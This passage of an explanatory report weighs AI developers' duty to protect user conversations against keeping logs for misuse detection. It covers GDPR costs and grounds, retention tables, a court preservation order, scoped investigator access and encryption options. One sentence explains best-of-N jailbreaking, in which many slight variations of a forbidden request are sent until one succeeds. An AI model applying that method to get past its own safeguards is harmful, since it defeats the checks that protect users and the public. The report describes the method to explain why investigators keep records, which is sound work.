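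In the same survey, 52% of board members said that investment in cybersecurity had risen over the previous three years. Staff time for data protection had increased at 54% of their organisations, and time for other security work had increased at 49%. These figures suggest that many budgets grew and that other security work also gained, though less than data protection did. Of all respondents, 82% attributed the changes in their security to the GDPR at least to a small extent.

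RSM's survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what these organisations would have spent without the GDPR. Only 104 board members took part, and all their answers are opinions. A board member who thinks the focus on data protection is excessive may be comparing it with an earlier period when the organisation neglected data protection. The survey is reasonable evidence that some displacement occurred, but it doesn't show how much or whether security became worse overall.

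Neither source is about AI developers or shows how they would divide a security budget between model weights and user data. The argument applies most strongly where one small team guards both, because a month spent documenting how the memory store works leaves that team less time to work on the isolated hardware around the weights. The argument applies less to work done by lawyers and privacy specialists, who could not have built that hardware anyway.

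The cost of ordinary compliance also matters. Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*, interviewed representatives of 27 European organisations to estimate the cost of keeping personal data in emails confidential, teaching staff the data-protection rules, and restricting physical access to data. For an organisation with 5,000 employees and high-risk data, these measures cost about €2.5 million at the start and €2.6 million in recurring costs. The recurring costs were about €500 per employee, compared with at least €7,800 at an organisation of ten people. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger firms.

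Protecting a chatbot's logs would cost more, because none of those three requirements is as demanding as encrypting each user's logs with a separate key. But judging by the figures, basic compliance seems fairly cheap for a large developer and a much greater strain on a small one, which may have only a few engineers to protect everything.

Fines alone give companies little financial reason to pay even these costs. Selzer and colleagues found that the average fine involving Article 32 was €9 million for large companies, but only €1.1 million without the two largest. If the recurring costs are annual, a company would save money by paying a €1.1 million fine every year instead of buying the measures. Without a legal minimum, a developer that followed the Gordon–Loeb model and counted only fines would therefore spend little on protecting user data, and it would not necessarily spend the savings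 on protecting weights.

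## Who may read conversations, and how long should they be kept?

A developer can spend less on protecting conversation logs by keeping fewer of them and letting fewer people open them. Both steps help protect privacy but often conflict with safety work, because investigators need records to detect misuse. A developer may also have a commercial interest in training on conversations that its business customers want deleted.

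### What each rationale recommends

Early deletion limits what a thief can take. An intruder who spends one day copying a log store would get about 550 days of conversations if the service keeps them for 18 months, but only 31 if it deletes them after 30 days. Deletion helps much less against an intruder who stays for months. At one of the inference providers that Dragos studied, attackers could read prompts for about four months. Storing conversations for 30 days would have exposed about 150 days of them, and storing nothing would still have exposed about 120. Limiting the number of readers also matters, since anyone who can open conversations could look up a former partner's or lose their login to a phishing email.

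Investigators want records because some misuse can't be seen in a single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Anthropic adds that thieves using a business's stolen login are hard to spot unless the business's traffic is monitored for abnormal behaviour. Since June 2026 it has therefore kept all prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero data retention. It also wants people to read some of them, because a reviewer can confirm real misuse and rule out false alarms.

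Anthropic's public explanations don't show how much more misuse 30 days of records would reveal than seven. The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that a month is useful but short, since Xiaomi's lasted 20 days and Alibaba's about three months. Software that checks a rolling 30-day window could still notice the longer campaign while it was happening, but an investigator would need older records to learn how it began.

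The main commercial reason to keep conversations is to train on them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. Anthropic has since asked consumers whether it may train on their conversations. If they agree, it can keep the data for up to five years, compared with the 30 days it allows itself to remove a deleted chat.

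Many business customers want the opposite. One consultant said companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day rule (Forlini, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, 2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. OpenAI saw an opportunity and in August announced a way to monitor its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Some customers are also considering models they can run on their own equipment, although these are usually less capable and need more technical staff.

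However, businesses don't always want less data kept, because some need records of what their own employees do with AI. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance service that stores transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years by default. These customers object to someone else holding the records.

### Current rules at three developers

The table summarises the companies' own policies: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its rules for business developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The API connects a business's own software to a model.

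| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit; temporary chats 72 hours |
| Chats used for training | No fixed limit; a copy separated from the account can outlast deletion | Up to five years, with identifying details removed | As for ordinary chats, but up to three years if a person has reviewed them |
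| Flagged chats | Longer if security or the law requires it | Text up to two years, the software's risk scores up to seven | Longer if security or abuse prevention requires it; up to three years if reviewed |
| Business chats | API: up to 30 days, or none with approved zero retention; Enterprise: the customer's administrator decides | API: up to 30 days, or none with zero retention, except for the newest models and flagged chats | The customer's administrator decides |
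| Who may review them | API: staff, in some cases, if software flags the content | Newest models: a small group of approved reviewers, for example when software flags the content | Trained reviewers, including outside contractors, for both quality and safety |

The reviewer row is incomplete because the companies publish less about who reads conversations than about how long they keep them. Anthropic's entry describes its promise to businesses that previously had zero retention. OpenAI's retention page for ChatGPT does not cover human review, although leaked documents described earlier show that people have read some users' prompts.

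Suppose the tenant deletes the conversation about the rent. OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless an exception applies. If the tenant saved the lease to ChatGPT's file library, however, the lease stays there until they delete it separately. Google deletes the conversation from the tenant's account, but if a reviewer has already read it, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to contractors, but the text may still contain the landlord's name and address.

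Users can avoid some of this with temporary chats, which OpenAI does not train on or add to the user's memory store. Employees have less control. Google warns that people with a work or school account may not be able to change, or even see, how long it keeps their chats.

"Zero retention" has exceptions too. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review and report them. It may also withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

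### GDPR grounds for keeping flagged conversations

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal ground for each use of personal data. Google relies on four. It answers users' questions under its contract with them, asks for their consent for features such as Memory, and complies with legal demands under its legal obligations. It relies on "legitimate interests" both to improve its models and to detect abuse.

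Legitimate interests is the most plausible ground for keeping flagged conversations. Consent would work poorly, since someone planning a fraud could withdraw it. Contract is also weak. The CJEU held in a 2023 case about Meta that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the service, and a chatbot can answer a question without keeping the conversation for two years. The "legal obligation" ground covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American reporting duty does not qualify by itself.

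To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the user's rights do not outweigh it. The first condition is easy to meet, since the GDPR's recitals recognise both preventing fraud and reporting possible crimes to the authorities as legitimate interests. The other two are harder to meet, partly because software flags many innocent people.

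Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and detection software catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, it would flag 95 harmful and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever harmful conversations are rare. A company could justify keeping all the flagged conversations for a few weeks while it checks them, but it would struggle to justify keeping the 10,000 harmless ones for two years.

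To keep sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, a company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interests. The exception for legal claims might cover a conversation in which someone planned an attack and mentioned an illness. It is much less likely to cover one in which a user wrote about self-harm and threatened nobody else, though safety software may flag both. Article 10 separately restricts data about criminal offences, and it is debatable whether that includes a note that someone probably tried to write malware.

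Users can also object to the processing, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A confirmed attempt to build a weapon would be such a reason, but a single doubtful flag probably would not. When a developer serves business customers and keeps flagged conversations to enforce its own policy, it is arguably a controller for those conversations, even if it is a processor for everything else. It would then need its own legal ground for keeping them.

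### A court order to stop deleting

On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They feared that some of that evidence was disappearing as users deleted chats.

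According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Nor did it affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had never stored their data. OpenAI kept the preserved conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

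VentureBeat reported that users were angry to learn that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. The programmer Simon Willison predicted that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies a court order could not undermine. Few providers could promise that, because an American court can order any company within its jurisdiction to preserve evidence.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It still had to keep some conversations dated April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted then were still within the 30-day deletion window when the order arrived. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Keeping Europeans' deleted chats had been especially hard to reconcile with European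 law because an American court order is not a legal obligation under the GDPR.

In a separate dispute, the publishers sought conversations from OpenAI. They first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it excluded the chats preserved in 2025.

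OpenAI had handed over the sample in December 2025, but with so much redacted that the court reportedly called it unusable, which illustrates how removing personal details can also remove the evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the case was still awaiting a ruling in November, so OpenAI may still hold the 2025 conversations.

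A promise to delete data within 30 days therefore holds only if nobody sues during that time. The safest customers had contracts under which OpenAI stored none of their data, an option consumers could not buy.

### One request for six months of conversations

Suppose software flags three conversations from one consumer account within ten days. In each, the user asked for help with a program that encrypts files and deletes backups, as ransomware does. A misuse investigator asks to read all 400 of the user's conversations from the last six months. The approved version of the request, shown below, is one reasonable way to handle the case.

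| | What the investigator requests | What the company approves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check for misuse | Find out whether the user is building ransomware and whether other accounts are involved |
| Approval | The investigator's manager | The manager and a privacy officer from another team |
| Scope | All 400 conversations, uploaded files and the memory store | The three flagged conversations and any others that an automated search links to ransomware |
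| Time limit | Until the case closes | 14 days, using a viewer that blocks copying |
| Audit record | A note in the case file | An automatic entry for every conversation opened, which the investigator cannot change |
| Deletion | When convenient | Irrelevant copies within seven days; evidence after two years, unless a legal case requires it for longer |

A specific purpose allows a narrower scope. The search finds 22 more conversations, of which 18 concern the same program and four are false alarms, including a question about backing up family photos. The investigator has then read 25 conversations, about 6% of the total. The other 375, some of which are about the user's divorce, remain unread. The search could miss conversations in which the user disguised the subject. If the 18 relevant ones give good reason to look further, the investigator can make a second request.

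Getting two approvals takes time, so if one of the conversations suggested that an attack on a hospital was hours away, the company should let a single manager approve access and have the privacy officer review the decision the next day.

The retention rules also limit what the investigator can find. OpenAI normally removes chats within 30 days after the user deletes them, and Google normally keeps temporary chats for only 72 hours. A careful criminal would use these options, so six months of history is most complete for people who never tried to hide anything, which is another reason to search it narrowly.

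Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation retained under the 30-day rule, and reviewers cannot alter the log. The log deters reviewers from opening conversations out of curiosity only if somebody checks it, so a privacy officer could compare a sample of entries with the approved requests every month. The entries should identify conversations by number, because copying the text into the log would create another set of conversations to protect. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people can ask when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. The log should therefore record the dates and reasons in a form that the company can give to the user.

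When the case closes, the company keeps the 21 relevant conversations and deletes its copies of the four false alarms. If the user turns out to teach computer security, the company should delete all the copies and correct the original flag. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a mistaken risk score kept for seven years could count against the user whenever the software flags something else.

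### Monitoring staff

Protecting weights from insiders creates the opposite conflict, because the company has to collect personal data about its own employees. The draft SL5 standard bases its staff screening on American clearance forms, which cover relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Security teams also record when employees log in, which files they open and what they try to copy. The GDPR protects employees as well as customers, and California's privacy law has fully covered employees since January 2023.

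European employers can rarely rely on consent to monitoring, because an employee who fears for their job is not free to refuse. They usually have to rely on legitimate interests instead, which means showing that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered a company that had read an engineer's messages, including some to his brother and fiancée. The court asked whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. By those criteria, recording every attempt to copy a weight file is much easier to defend than recording every engineer's screen all day. Criminal-record checks also need a basis in national law, so a company can't simply extend American vetting to an office in Paris.

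Two well-known cases show that staff records can cause serious harm. In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had recorded employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The practice came to light after a configuration error briefly made the notes visible across the company. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

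Vetting files also matter for the safety rationale, because a spy who stole them would learn which of the people guarding an AI developer's weights had debts or relatives abroad, and could use this to recruit or blackmail them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the decision about each employee and deleting most of each employee's vetting answers. That makes the next screening less effective, because there are fewer old answers to compare with the new ones. The developer could instead store the answers on a separate system, but it would then have another sensitive database to protect.

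A company can also protect users' privacy by monitoring its staff. The audit record in the ransomware case, for example, documents the investigator's work. If a company removed that record to protect the investigator, users would have less protection from prying employees.

### Summaries of usage

A developer often wants to know how people use a model without needing to know what any one person wrote. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose and described it in December 2024. It works in four steps:

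1. A model reads each conversation and notes its general subject, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again leaving out private details, and the system discards groups with too few users or conversations.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts see the descriptions and totals.

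With Anthropic's Clio, an analyst might learn that 2% of conversations are about disputes with landlords without reading any tenant's conversation. Anthropic estimated that Clio costs about $50 per 100,000 conversations. The company used it to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, though each conversation had looked harmless on its own. OpenAI used a related method for the study of ChatGPT use cited earlier, in which software classified the messages and no researcher read them.

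Discarding small groups protects individuals but hides a lone user trying to make a weapon. Summaries can show that a new kind of misuse is spreading, but an investigator still needs the conversations to decide whether a particular person is responsible. The developer also has to keep the conversations long enough to summarise them, and analysing them automatically still counts as processing under the GDPR.

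Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, so an identifying detail could slip through. Google researchers proposed a system with a mathematical guarantee in 2025, called Urania. It adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the results much. The guarantee, known as differential privacy, is roughly that

P(result with the conversation) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it)

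Here *P* is probability and ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy the system can lose. If ε is 0.1, including one conversation can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the descriptions less detailed and hides small groups.

### Records that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic have developed ways to look for misuse across many conversations without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls the company's version Private Safety Processing. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, explains how it works. When software flags or samples an exchange, the system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where it stays for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and can run further automated checks.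 If it finds a problem, its staff see the type and severity of the risk, but no text. The customer can investigate and choose whether to share the conversation.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the Anthropic system mentioned earlier, also lets customers hold the encryption keys. Its alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many of them restrict who may see certain information and already employ people cleared to see it.

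Storage is cheap. At 8 kilobytes per exchange, as assumed earlier, a bank that stored a million exchanges a day would hold 240 gigabytes after 30 days, which would cost about $6 a month at typical cloud prices. Long sessions with agents could require a hundred times more storage, but that would still cost only about $600 a month. Staff time would cost more. If one exchange in 10,000 produced an alert and each alert took five minutes to check, the bank would need a full-time reviewer.

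The larger weakness is that the customer itself may be misusing the model. MiniMax, which set up a shell company to collect Claude's replies, would have ignored any alerts it received. OpenAI can suspend such a customer when it sees a severe alert, but it can't read the conversation to check whether the alert was correct. These systems therefore suit customers the developer has already vetted, and both companies restrict zero retention to approved or eligible businesses.

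OpenAI began phasing in its system for API customers on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic's was due to be phased in from the autumn. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models released as late as November, still describes the 30-day rule as the default and offers eligible customers zero retention as a temporary arrangement. Consumers get neither system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's zero-retention promise does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

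### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it, which ordinary disk encryption does not do. The processor keeps a program and its data in a sealed area of memory that the computer's owner cannot normally read. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the program running there. If the statement matches a program that outside experts have inspected, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it.

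The same hardware can protect weights. The developer encrypts them and releases the key only to a processor running the approved program. An employee who controlled the server could then copy neither the weights nor the prompts. Few other controls serve both safety and privacy so directly, but a flaw in the hardware could expose both the weights and the prompts at once.

In 2024 Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, found that the technology slowed typical queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%. The largest models run on many chips at once, so they could slow down more. Engineers also can't look inside a running service when it fails, and outside experts need to inspect every new version of the program. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of these protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. The method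 therefore protects better against a remote intruder or a curious employee than against a state that can get into the data centre.

Software that detects misuse can run inside the sealed area and release only a warning, much as in OpenAI's system for businesses. But nobody could read the conversation later unless the software had saved it.

Besides Apple, Google has offered such a service since November 2025 for certain features on its Pixel phones, and Meta uses one to summarise WhatsApp messages. Google's Gemini app doesn't protect all its chats this way, since human reviewers read some of them. Anthropic published a design in 2025 that would protect both weights and prompts.

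### Keys that only the user holds

A service can also encrypt saved conversations with a key that only the user has. Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton launched in 2025, works this way. The model has to read the prompt to answer it, but Proton stores the conversation in a form it cannot decrypt. When the user returns, their device decrypts the history and sends the relevant part back to the model. A thief who copied Proton's stored conversations, or a court that obtained them from Proton, would get unreadable text.

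Many business services let customers control their own encryption keys. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says its customers can do this, but a service that uses those keys to show an employee old chats can read the chats while it does so. Controlling the key mainly lets the customer withdraw it later.

If the provider can't decrypt saved conversations, users who lose their key lose their history. The provider can't train on the conversations, and it needs help from the user's device to search them or build a memory store. It also can't investigate misuse afterwards. The investigator in the ransomware case could still see a warning from software that checked each prompt as it arrived, but could not read the six months of conversations or find out whether the warning was a mistake.

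Encrypted messaging apps partly avoid this problem because someone who receives a threat can report it and share the message. A conversation with a chatbot usually involves only one human, who is unlikely to report their own request for malware. A provider could require the user to unlock a flagged conversation before using the service again, but a guilty user could open another account.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that its long-term plans for ChatGPT included encrypting messages on the user's device. This would be sensible for an ordinary chatbot if the software that checks prompts as they arrive catches most serious misuse. It is harder to justify for models that could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, because investigators may need to connect requests that each looked harmless. A developer could let users hold the encryption keys to their conversations with its weaker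 models and keep readable records for 30 days for its strongest, provided it tells users which rule applies before they start typing.
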